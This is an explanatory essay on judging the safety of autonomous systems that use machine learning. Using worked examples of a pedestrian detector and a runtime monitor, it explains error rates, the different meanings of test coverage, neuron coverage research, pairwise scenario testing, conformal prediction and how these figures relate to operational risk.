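# Measuring the safety of autonomous systems that use machine learning: coverage, error rates and operational risk

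## Coverage, error rates and the safety claims they are meant to support

Many vehicles, aircraft and robots now contain components whose behaviour is learned from examples instead of programmed rule by rule. Engineers train a model on thousands of labelled examples, such as street images with every pedestrian marked. A system with at least one such component is called a learning-enabled system. When developers argue that such a system is robust, they tend to quote three kinds of figure: how much their tests covered, how often the trained component raised a false alarm, and how often it missed something it should have caught. These figures are informative, but they do not measure harm, which is much of the reason safety claims are difficult to judge.

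### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a car with a camera, a detector, a runtime monitor and brakes. The camera delivers many images a second. The detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, reports whether a pedestrian is in the car's path and attaches a confidence score. The runtime monitor checks the detector during operation and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on the detector's output. The car stops if the detector reports a pedestrian and slows down if the monitor raises an alarm.

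An autonomous system usually has perception components that build a model of its surroundings and a planner that turns that model into a path, as described in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023). *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can check: the trained component's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs, and the state of the whole machine, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. An input monitor typically checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data.

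*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for the US defense research agency DARPA, compared two electronic braking systems. Engineers could provide safety assurance for the one operated by a driver, but not for the one that adds a vision sensor, a trained network and a controller that adapts to the car. The automated car also runs in a closed loop, in which the model's outputs change what the car does and therefore what the camera captures next. A test on stored images lacks this loop because the next image is the same whatever the detector outputs.

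A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, the car might be approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h without slowing. A missed detection can cause this hazard, but it may have no effect if the pedestrian is far away or the detector finds them a moment later. Operational risk combines how often harm occurs in real use, per kilometre, hour or mission, with how severe it is.

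Risk therefore depends on where and how people use the machine. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. The operational profile is how often each condition or input occurs. Two cars with the same design domain can have quite different profiles if one is driven mostly on empty ring roads and the other mostly near schools. A system can also encounter something unexpected within its domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a sunny freeway.

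A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Coverage and error rates usually serve as evidence for the narrowest claims, and whether they are enough to support the broader ones is a separate question.

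### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose the developer tests the car's detector on 10,000 images, 100 of which show a pedestrian in the car's path. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the path (100 images) | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| No pedestrian in the path (9,900 images) | 99 false positives (FP) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) |

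The false negative rate is the share of events needing detection that the detector misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.

False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 10 / 100 = 10 per cent

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 99 / 9,900 = 1 per cent

Machine learning papers more often report the true positive rate, or recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. Recall here is 90 per cent.

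Accuracy, the share of all images the detector got right, can mislead when pedestrians are rare. The detector's accuracy is 98.9 per cent (9,891 of 10,000 images), but a useless detector that never reports a pedestrian would be right on 9,900 images and score 99 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of this problem for any rare phenomenon. The two separate rates avoid it because each uses only its own row of the table, so neither changes when the tester adds more empty streets. For the same reason, they do not show how common pedestrians are. Only 90 of the detector's 189 reports of a pedestrian are correct, a precision of 48 per cent, even though the false positive rate is 1 per cent.

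Both rates also depend on the confidence threshold an engineer chooses. The detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence score is above that threshold, so a lower threshold detects more pedestrians but produces more false detections. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. This area is useful for comparing detectors, but a car on the road runs at one threshold, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the safety case to include the rates at that threshold.

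### Whose miss, and of what?

A monitor also has error rates, so reports of "the false negative rate" are easy to misread. When the detector misses a pedestrian, that is a false negative for the detector. The monitor is supposed to flag such misses, so if it raises an alarm, the same image counts as a true positive for the monitor.

Suppose the monitor runs on the same 10,000 images. It raises an alarm on 6 of the 10 missed pedestrians, on 81 of the 99 false detections, and on 198 of the 9,891 images that the detector handled correctly. Its rates depend on what it was supposed to catch:

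| Component | Reference event | Events | Missed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A pedestrian is in the path | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Monitor | The detector's output is wrong | 109 | 22 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Monitor | The detector has missed a pedestrian | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.8% |

The last two rows describe the same monitor, so a brochure could quote 20 per cent and an assessor 40 per cent, and both figures would be correct. A figure of 4 per cent would also be correct, because neither component responds to 4 of the 100 images with a pedestrian. A rate means little unless its author names the component and the reference event.

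Researchers who build monitors make this choice explicitly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges one monitor against all misperceptions and then against only the hazardous ones, in a scenario where a stopped car lies ahead. An ideal monitor would step in only for the hazardous ones. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021) applies the four outcomes to a component that supervises a network, and picks the alarm threshold from an acceptable false positive rate. It does this because the inputs that will cause trouble in service are unknown during training, and the few troublesome examples an engineer does have may not represent the rest. The developer can therefore fix the false positive rate in advance, at least for conditions like those in the validation data, but has to accept the resulting miss rate.

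*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) instead scores a monitor by its effect on the system, using three quantities: safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost because of the monitor). If every missed pedestrian in the example carried the same weight, the monitor would remove six units of hazard and leave four. The availability cost would be the car's needless slowing.

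### Five meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has a less settled meaning than "error rate". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the broadest definition, which is the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives. This definition does not specify the objectives, and engineers and statisticians use the word for at least five different percentages. The table gives illustrative examples.

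| Use | What the percentage counts | What 90 per cent might mean for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | Internal elements of a program or network that tests have exercised | Tests ran 90% of the branches in the braking software |
| Scenario coverage | Listed operating conditions, or combinations of them, that tests have included | Tests included 54 of 60 combinations of weather, light and road type |
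| Fault-detection coverage | Faults that built-in checks catch | Self-tests catch 90% of dangerous camera faults |
| Coverage in selective prediction | Inputs on which the system lets the model act | The car relies on the detector in 90% of images and turns cautious in the rest |
| Coverage in conformal prediction | Cases in which a set of candidate answers contains the truth | The true object is on the detector's shortlist 90% of the time |

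Structural coverage criteria vary in strictness. The weakest requires only that every statement run at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation uses for its most critical software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", three tests suffice: both conditions true, only the obstacle absent, and only the motion absent. Neuron coverage applies the idea to neural networks by counting the neurons that a test set activates, although Ellis and colleagues report that later research found it insufficient as a testing metric.

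Scenario coverage depends entirely on which scenarios someone chose to list, and it records that a test took place, whether or not the system passed. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), which proposes choosing driving test images by risk, states, "Coverage alone does not measure perception quality." For example, if a developer tests a foggy crossing at dusk, the scenario counts as covered even if the detector misses everyone on the crossing.

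In selective prediction, the system acts on the model's output only when the model's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise falls back on something safer, such as slowing down. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures of performance: the remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong with confidence above the threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share it gets right above the threshold. Their sum is the coverage. On a set of German traffic sign images, some methods kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80 per cent with a remaining error rate below 0.1 per cent, so coverage was also above 80 per cent. Higher coverage does not mean greater safety, because a car that always used the fallback would have a remaining error rate of zero and a coverage of zero, though it would make little progress.

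Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The National Academies illustrate it with photographs of a fox squirrel, for which the method returns lists of animals that vary in length and are built to contain the right one with 99 per cent probability. That guarantee applies on average, over cases like those used for calibration. It can hold even when the set is useless for driving. The set "pedestrian, cyclist, signpost" may contain the right answer every time and still not allow the planner to predict whether the thing ahead will step into the road.

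### How these figures became evidence

Structural coverage comes from software testing, and aviation gave it regulatory force. DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, set out how developers can satisfy regulators that airborne software does its job. For level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178B called for modified condition/decision coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues, who came from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, explain that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, that statistical methods for physical devices did not carry over to software, and that nobody can test every possible input. Coverage therefore became a measure of how complete the testing was, rather than of software quality.

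Code coverage works well for conventional software because testers first write tests from the requirements, then look for code that those tests never ran. Such code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the analysis as a check on the completeness of requirements-based tests that also helps to show the absence of unintended function. This reasoning fails for a trained component. Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, observes that nothing in its source code traces back to a requirement. A single image will also run nearly all of a typical network's code, since every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, and the numbers that training produced determine the network's behaviour.

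Fault-detection coverage comes from functional safety, the discipline concerned with equipment that must respond correctly to faults, where it is called diagnostic coverage. Standards such as IEC 61508 for programmable equipment and ISO 26262 for road vehicles use it for hardware. Suppose a camera unit develops 100 dangerous faults per billion hours and its self-tests catch 90 of them. Diagnostic coverage is then 90 per cent, and engineers enter the 10 undetected faults per billion hours directly into the risk calculation. The coverage figure is useful because it feeds into this calculation, which relies on faults having a rate that engineers can estimate.

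When a detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun, it is doing what its training led it to do, not breaking down. How often this happens depends on how often the car meets a low sun. Saying that a runtime monitor "covers" 60 per cent of missed pedestrians hides the difference between these misses and breakdowns. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) defines a fault as the supposed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure, and notes that "error" has a separate meaning in machine learning theory.

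False positive and false negative rates come from detection theory, which developed around radar in the middle of the twentieth century. A radar operator had to decide whether a faint echo was an aircraft, and could always catch more aircraft by tolerating more false alarms. Plotting one rate against the other let researchers measure the quality of the equipment separately from the caution of the operator. Machine learning adopted these methods, and researchers now use them to compare monitors as well as detectors. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) compares monitors by the area under the ROC curve and by their error rates at fixed settings.

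These figures appear in safety cases partly on merit and partly because they are convenient and developers have few alternatives. Anyone with a labelled data set can compute the rates in an afternoon, and a buyer can rank the results of suppliers who use the same data set. Developers can check conventional software against a written specification, but nobody can specify in pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, and mathematical proof methods do not yet scale to large vision networks. Verification therefore "is forced to rely on testing", according to the National Academies, which includes tests for coverage of the operating domain and tests to estimate error rates.

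### DARPA's search for a measure of assurance

Dissatisfaction with existing methods led DARPA (2017) to announce a large research programme, Assured Autonomy, in August 2017, managed by Neema. The agency argued that safety standards had been developed for systems with a human in control, on the assumption that a system would not keep learning after deployment. Proving safety by comparing accident counts with those of human operators would take millions of physical trials and perhaps decades. Simulation could reduce the number of trials but offered little confidence about rare, severe events. DARPA wanted tools that would show whether a system met explicit safety goals and would yield "a measure of assurance that can also evolve with the system".

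DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, describes the aim as continual assurance, in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it as the system and its environment change. Neema's briefing accordingly included an "Assurance Measure" alongside the runtime monitors. It also kept the older figures, listing ways to maximise test coverage among the research tasks. One illustrative target was to cut the number of physical trials needed for assurance, which the briefing put at 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000.

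Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, define an assurance measure as a probability expressing confidence that a system has a stated property. They apply the measure to properties of the whole system, and tried it on an autonomous aviation system. For an aircraft, the property might be staying on the runway, which is very different from the share of images a network labels correctly.

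An aircraft demonstration in the same programme illustrates the difference. Cofer's team used a network that estimated the position of the runway centreline from camera images to guide the steering. They deliberately trained it badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors checked whether the aircraft's estimated distance from the centreline was safe, and could order it to slow or halt. The goals were to keep the aircraft on the runway and to avoid stopping it there unnecessarily. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported on the first phase, with demonstrations on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle, and listed "improving coverage for hazard scenarios" as work still to be done in the second.

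### From a test result to a claim about harm

A test result and a safety claim can be worded so similarly that the gap between them is easy to underestimate. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a detector that found 87 per cent of the traffic lights in a test set. To turn this result into a claim about a car, the developer must also claim that the lights in the data set represent those the car will meet. Even then, the result does not show what the car does when it misses a light. Their list of possible objections to a safety case includes "Metrics fail to adequately measure safety."

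The National Academies distinguish evaluating the model from evaluating the application, meaning the integrated system in the setting where people will use it. They found that methods for evaluating applications are much less developed, and concluded that general performance metrics are not usually enough to judge safety.

Suppose two delivery vans carry the same detector, which misses one pedestrian encounter in ten, so both have a false negative rate of 10 per cent. One van works a fenced depot at walking pace and meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km. The other drives through a town centre at 50 km/h, where a collision could kill, and meets two every kilometre. Over 1,000 km, the expected number of missed encounters is 0.1 for the depot van and 200 for the town van. How many of those 200 would end in a collision depends on the monitor, the brakes and the pedestrians themselves.

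## Checking what a coverage figure shows

The supplier of the detector in those two vans might also say that its tests reached 95 per cent coverage. Like the false negative rate, this figure would be the same for the depot and the town centre. Its meaning depends on what the supplier counted. Structural, scenario and conformal coverage can each be high for reasons that have little to do with safety.

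### Neuron coverage worked by hand

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer. In many networks it outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron coverage compares that output with a chosen threshold:

Neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test / all neurons

DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced the measure as a counterpart to the share of program statements that tests run.

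*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses an example network small enough to calculate by hand. The network takes two numbers, p and q, instead of an image, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A neuron outputs zero when its formula gives a negative number.

A1 = 4p + q; A2 = −2q; A3 = q − p

B1 = 2×A1 − 7×A2 + A3; B2 = 3×A1 + 6×A2 − 5×A3; B3 = −A1 + 4×A2 + 9×A3

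| Test input (p, q) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (3, −1) | 11 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 45 | 0 |

With the threshold at zero, the first test activates four of the six neurons, for a coverage of 67 per cent. The second activates the other two, A2 and B2, so the two tests together reach 100 per cent. The formula does not include the right answer, so coverage is the same whether or not the network answered correctly. If the tester raises the threshold to 5, coverage by the same two tests drops to 33 per cent.

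Real networks behave similarly. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of LeNet-1, a small network, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Neuron coverage was 100 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 24 per cent at 0.75.

Several refinements make full coverage harder to reach:

- **Range coverage** (k-multisection neuron coverage) divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections, and counts the sections that tests reach. Suppose B3 ranged from 0 to 8 in training and the tester uses four sections. The first two tests both give 8, so they reach only one of the four.
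- **Boundary coverage** counts how often tests push neurons outside their training range. The input (0, 1.25) would do this by driving B3 to 10. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper end.
- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Sun and colleagues also adapted modified condition/decision coverage, the aviation criterion under which tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. They treated a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. In the strictest version, called sign-sign coverage, the tester needs two inputs. Changing from one input to the other must switch the decision neuron on or off, and the condition neuron must be the only neuron in its layer that switches.

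The first two tests in the table achieve 100 per cent neuron coverage but cover none of the nine A–B pairs. All three A neurons change state between the two tests, so nobody can attribute a change in the B layer to any one of them. Between the second and third tests, A1 is the only A neuron that changes. When it switches on, B1 switches on and B3 switches off, which covers two of the nine pairs, or 22 per cent.

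Looser versions of MC/DC coverage accept a large enough change in a neuron's value in place of a change in its sign. Using the same images of digits, Usman and colleagues measured 5.8 per cent coverage on LeNet-1 with the sign-sign version and 100 per cent with the loosest. A supplier could honestly call either figure "MC/DC coverage".

### Whether higher coverage finds more defects

Researchers have mostly tested neuron coverage against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network get them wrong. If coverage measures the quality of a test set, sets with higher coverage should expose more of these errors.

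Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict a car's steering angle from camera images. They altered the images with two standard attack algorithms, adding a term that favours activity in more neurons. A suite's neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of its images that the network got wrong in only two of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, and a negative correlation in 33.

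Raising coverage also distorted the tests. In one suite of handwritten digits, coverage rose by about 40 per cent, but the network then classified 45 per cent of the images as "8". Images of an 8 already activate more neurons, so pushing every digit towards an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

The method may explain part of the result, since the attack and the added coverage term compete. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the researchers gave coverage more weight. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, another early tool, and again found no strong positive link between coverage and defects. Many of the driving scenes these tools produced were completely white but kept their original steering labels.

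Some earlier work had reported that high-coverage testing was good at finding faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, but few natural images. A search aimed at adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere in that space, so the earlier results were probably due to the search rather than to high coverage.

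Testing and retraining a network for coverage may not make it more robust, meaning able to tolerate larger alterations to its input before its answer changes. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, attacked each in three ways and retrained it on the altered images, giving 100 networks in all. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with one robustness score, at −0.16 to −0.29 on a scale from −1 to +1, and not significantly with another. For almost every coverage criterion, gains in coverage did not correlate with gains in robustness. Because the study compares networks, it is better evidence on whether a well-covered network is robust than on whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

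Dong and colleagues suggest that the analogy with software fails at the repair stage. A programmer can fix a bug without changing the rest of the program, but retraining can produce a rather different network.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether coverage helps with repair, using four image data sets. They rotated, blurred or otherwise altered images to produce ones that the networks got wrong, then sorted these by whether they activated additional neurons. Networks retrained on the images that raised coverage were not significantly better on any of 11 quality measures than networks retrained on the others (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This gives a developer little reason to prefer images that raise coverage, though it does not prove that the two groups are equally useful.

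A coverage measure proposed in 2023, meant to improve on earlier ones, drops the threshold and measures how widely neuron outputs spread. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests at +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Its designers proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling one image set changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so it cannot show what share of the testing is done or when to stop. Older measures that use thresholds avoid these faults.

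Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties. A test set of only rare, difficult cases might find many faults while covering little. They add that researchers have evaluated coverage almost entirely on adversarial examples, and they call for a benchmark of real faults. This reliance on adversarial examples also limits the negative results, which may not hold for faults that occur without an attack, such as a detector missing a pedestrian against a low sun. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

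### Where neuron coverage helps

Coverage can reveal that a test set is narrow when accuracy does not. Usman and colleagues made six test sets, each with 800 images of digits, ranging from a set with only one digit to a set with all ten. Accuracy stayed between 95 and 98 per cent on all six, so a tester looking only at accuracy would not have noticed that one set contained a single digit. The set with all ten digits scored highest on 11 of 14 coverage settings.

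They also planted a backdoor in a network by training it to answer "7" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. As they added images with the square to a test set, range and boundary coverage rose, while basic neuron coverage and the condition/decision versions barely changed or even fell. Range and boundary coverage can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show whether those inputs are dangerous.

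The same researchers examined a small network for taxiing aircraft that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline, as the one in Cofer's demonstration does. Its 7,386 simulated test images activated only 68 per cent of its neurons at a threshold of zero. An engineer can investigate whether the neurons that no test activated are unnecessary or untested.

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. Yang and colleagues found that a coverage-driven tool uncovered fewer failures than direct attacks did, but retraining against those attacks did not fix the failures the tool found.

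Ashmore and Banks (2021), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, similarly conclude in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* that neuron-based coverage cannot give the confidence that coverage gives for conventional software. They still recommend it for comparing training data with independent test data, deciding whether to collect more data, generating inputs, choosing between networks that perform equally well, and watching for unusual activity during operation.

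### Sixteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Scenario coverage counts conditions in the world instead of neurons, so it is easier to connect to hazards. If the developer of the pedestrian-detecting car lists four possible values for each of five conditions (weather, light, road layout, speed, and the kind of person ahead), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

Testing every combination of values may cost too much, so testers often settle for covering every pair. Any two conditions have 16 pairs of values between them, so this takes at least 16 tests, and here 16 are enough. Each cell below is one test.

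| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | straight road, 20 km/h, adult | junction, 30 km/h, child | crossing, 40 km/h, cyclist | roundabout, 50 km/h, wheelchair user |
| Rain | junction, 40 km/h, wheelchair user | straight road, 50 km/h, cyclist | roundabout, 20 km/h, child | crossing, 30 km/h, adult |
| Fog | crossing, 50 km/h, child | roundabout, 40 km/h, adult | straight road, 30 km/h, wheelchair user | junction, 20 km/h, cyclist |
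| Snow | roundabout, 30 km/h, cyclist | crossing, 20 km/h, wheelchair user | junction, 50 km/h, adult | straight road, 40 km/h, child |

Every pair of values appears exactly once. If fog together with high speed is enough to make the detector fail, one of these tests has a chance of exposing it. The developer could report any of these figures for the same 16 tests:

| What the developer counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
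|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 160 | 640 | 25% |
| Full combinations | 16 | 1,024 | 1.6% |

Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. For example, the tests might include fog at dusk, a crossing in fog, and a crossing at dusk, but not a crossing in fog at dusk. If the detector fails only when all three conditions occur together, the developer can have 100 per cent pair coverage and no failed tests.

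Even testing all 1,024 combinations would cover only what the developer listed. The list may leave out reflections from a wet road or dirt on the lens. Adding a sixth condition with four values raises the total to 4,096, and the 16 tests then cover 0.4 per cent. The developer can also raise the percentage by merging values. With two values per condition, there are only 32 combinations, and 16 tests could cover half of them. Each listed value is a broad category, so one test in light mist may count as "fog". The percentage also gives every combination equal weight, however often it occurs on the road.

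Testers can avoid a handwritten list by using a trained model to compress each image into a few numerical features, then counting combinations of those features. According to Kim and colleagues, coverage measured this way correlates strongly with finding faults. But the model learns these features from its training data, so it may have no feature for a condition absent from that data.

### Whether any set of images can represent the world

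A developer might respond by collecting a huge number of images and assuming they will be varied enough. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that the way people choose images makes it impossible, in most domains, to show that such a collection represents the world.

Let N be the number of images the system could ever meet, and n the number in the test set. Let ρ be the correlation between an image being in the test set and the model getting it right. The expected squared error in the measured accuracy is:

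Mean squared error = average of ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the model's result across images, which is at most 1/4. In a simple random sample, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), which cancels the N − 1 in the formula, so the error depends almost entirely on n. A few thousand random images can therefore measure accuracy well, even if the world contains 10^400 possible images.

Developers rarely have a random sample. They collect images from search engines, volunteers or test drives, and sunny scenes are easier to photograph than dark ones. Suppose ρ² averages 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and the developer tests half of all possible images. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/400, so the typical error is about 5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would have the same typical error. The developer cannot calculate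 ρ from the test set, because that requires knowing how the model performs on images outside it.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception when a process produces an effectively random sample. If a hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, all of its X-rays from one year can represent the next year's, though only at that hospital. Similarly, the operator of a shuttle on a fixed route could draw recordings from that route at random and measure how often the detector fails there. The result would not apply to another town, and might not apply to the same route in winter.

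Their argument is about proving that a failure rate is below a stated limit. A biased set of images can still expose real failures, such as a missed pedestrian, but few failures on that set do not show that there will be few on the road. High neuron coverage does not solve this problem because, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out, a test set may score well simply by sharing the training set's biases.

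### When a 90 per cent guarantee fails in fog

Conformal prediction appears to offer something the other kinds of coverage lack, a percentage that is a probability backed by a proof. The developer sets aside labelled calibration images and scores each by how poorly the model's output fits the true answer. For 90 per cent coverage, the developer finds the cutoff that about 90 per cent of these scores fall below. On a new image, the system lists every answer whose score is below the cutoff.

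Because the resulting 90 per cent guarantee is only an average, it can hide a condition in which the lists are mostly wrong. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 9,900 of 10,000 images show clear conditions and 100 show fog at dusk:

| Condition | Images | Lists that contain the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,900 | 8,990 | 90.8% |
| Fog at dusk | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

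The 90 per cent figure holds even though the lists are wrong nine times out of ten in fog at dusk, when a driver would most want help. If a foggy season raises the share of images showing fog at dusk to 20 per cent, overall coverage falls to about 75 per cent. The guarantee no longer applies because the new images are not like the calibration images. The developer could calibrate separately for fog at dusk, but would need enough labelled images of it and would have to list it as a condition in advance.

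The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration images and the new one would not change any probabilities. Consecutive camera images violate this assumption because each resembles the one before. Koutsoukos writes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that, over a long sequence, a monitor using conformal methods to detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore keep accumulating evidence of unfamiliarity even when the images are familiar. One version of the monitor addresses this by using only a short sliding window, on the assumption that images within the window differ mainly by random noise. This assumption is more plausible when a car is cruising on an empty road than when it is turning into a busy street.

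### What to ask of a coverage claim

An assessor who reads "95 per cent coverage" in a safety case can start by asking what the missing 5 per cent is. If the developer can name the untested neurons, combinations or conditions, the assessor can ask whether any of them matters to a hazard. The assessor can then ask who drew up the list of items to cover, what threshold or grouping the developer used, and how many of the tests the system passed.

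None of these answers turns a coverage figure into a failure probability. Estimating that probability requires a sample of cases representative of real use and a count of the failures among them, and structural and scenario coverage provide neither. Conformal coverage estimates how often a model's list of possibilities omits the correct one, but only on average and for data similar to the calibration data, and an omission does not always lead to an accident. For the 16 tests above, a developer could defend this claim: "The tests included every pair of listed values, and the car stopped in time in all 16. No test combined fog, dusk and a crossing."

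## Checking what false positive and false negative rates show

Error rates, unlike coverage, measure how often something goes wrong. A developer can report them by counting the failures in a test as well as the conditions it included. Estimating risk from these rates requires several more facts, and a change in any one of those facts can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same false positive and false negative rates.

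### A monitor that doubles the risk or cuts it by 70 per cent

Consider a driverless shuttle with a pedestrian detector. All its numbers are invented for illustration. A pedestrian steps into its path once per 1,000 km, the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians, and half of the misses injure someone:

Injuries per km = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is five injuries per 10 million km. The operator then adds a runtime monitor that stops the shuttle whenever it raises an alarm. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the missed pedestrians in time, so injuries from misses fall to 0.5 per 10 million km. Its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent.

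The monitor checks the detector's output once per metre, or 1,000 times per km, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm per km on average. If the false alarms are independent, nearly every one causes its own needless stop. A sudden stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor or surprise the driver behind. Suppose one stop in a million injures someone. Needless stops then add ten injuries per 10 million km, bringing the total to 10.5 (1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per km), more than twice the risk without the monitor.

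Now suppose the false alarms come in bursts of ten, because a reflection in a shop window sets off the monitor for ten metres at a time. The monitor still averages one false alarm per km, so its false positive rate is still 0.1 per cent. But the shuttle stops only once per burst, or once every 10 km. Needless stops now add one injury per 10 million km, and the total is 1.5 injuries per 10 million km (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per km), 70 per cent below the risk without the monitor.

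Other facts can tip the balance too. The error rates are the same in every row of this table, which gives injuries per 10 million km:

| Situation | No monitor | With monitor: missed pedestrians | With monitor: needless stops | With monitor: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent false alarms | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| False alarms in bursts of ten | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Independent, but pedestrians step out ten times as often | 50 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
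| Bursts of ten, but pedestrians step out a tenth as often | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Independent, but a needless stop is a tenth as dangerous | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

An assessor who is given an error rate can ask what the tester counted as an event, whether the rate is per image or per encounter, and at which threshold it was measured. The assessor can also ask how often the event occurs in service, whether errors occur singly or in runs, and what each error makes the machine do.

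### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test runtime monitors on how well they recognise out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a network works on inputs like its training data and fails on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong outputs. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs can reject a correct output for an unfamiliar image and miss a wrong output for a familiar one.

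The boundary of "unfamiliar" is also a choice. When the researchers brightened a set of photographs step by step, one network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. Someone has to decide at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution. Checking whether an answer is wrong requires no such decision when the images are labelled.

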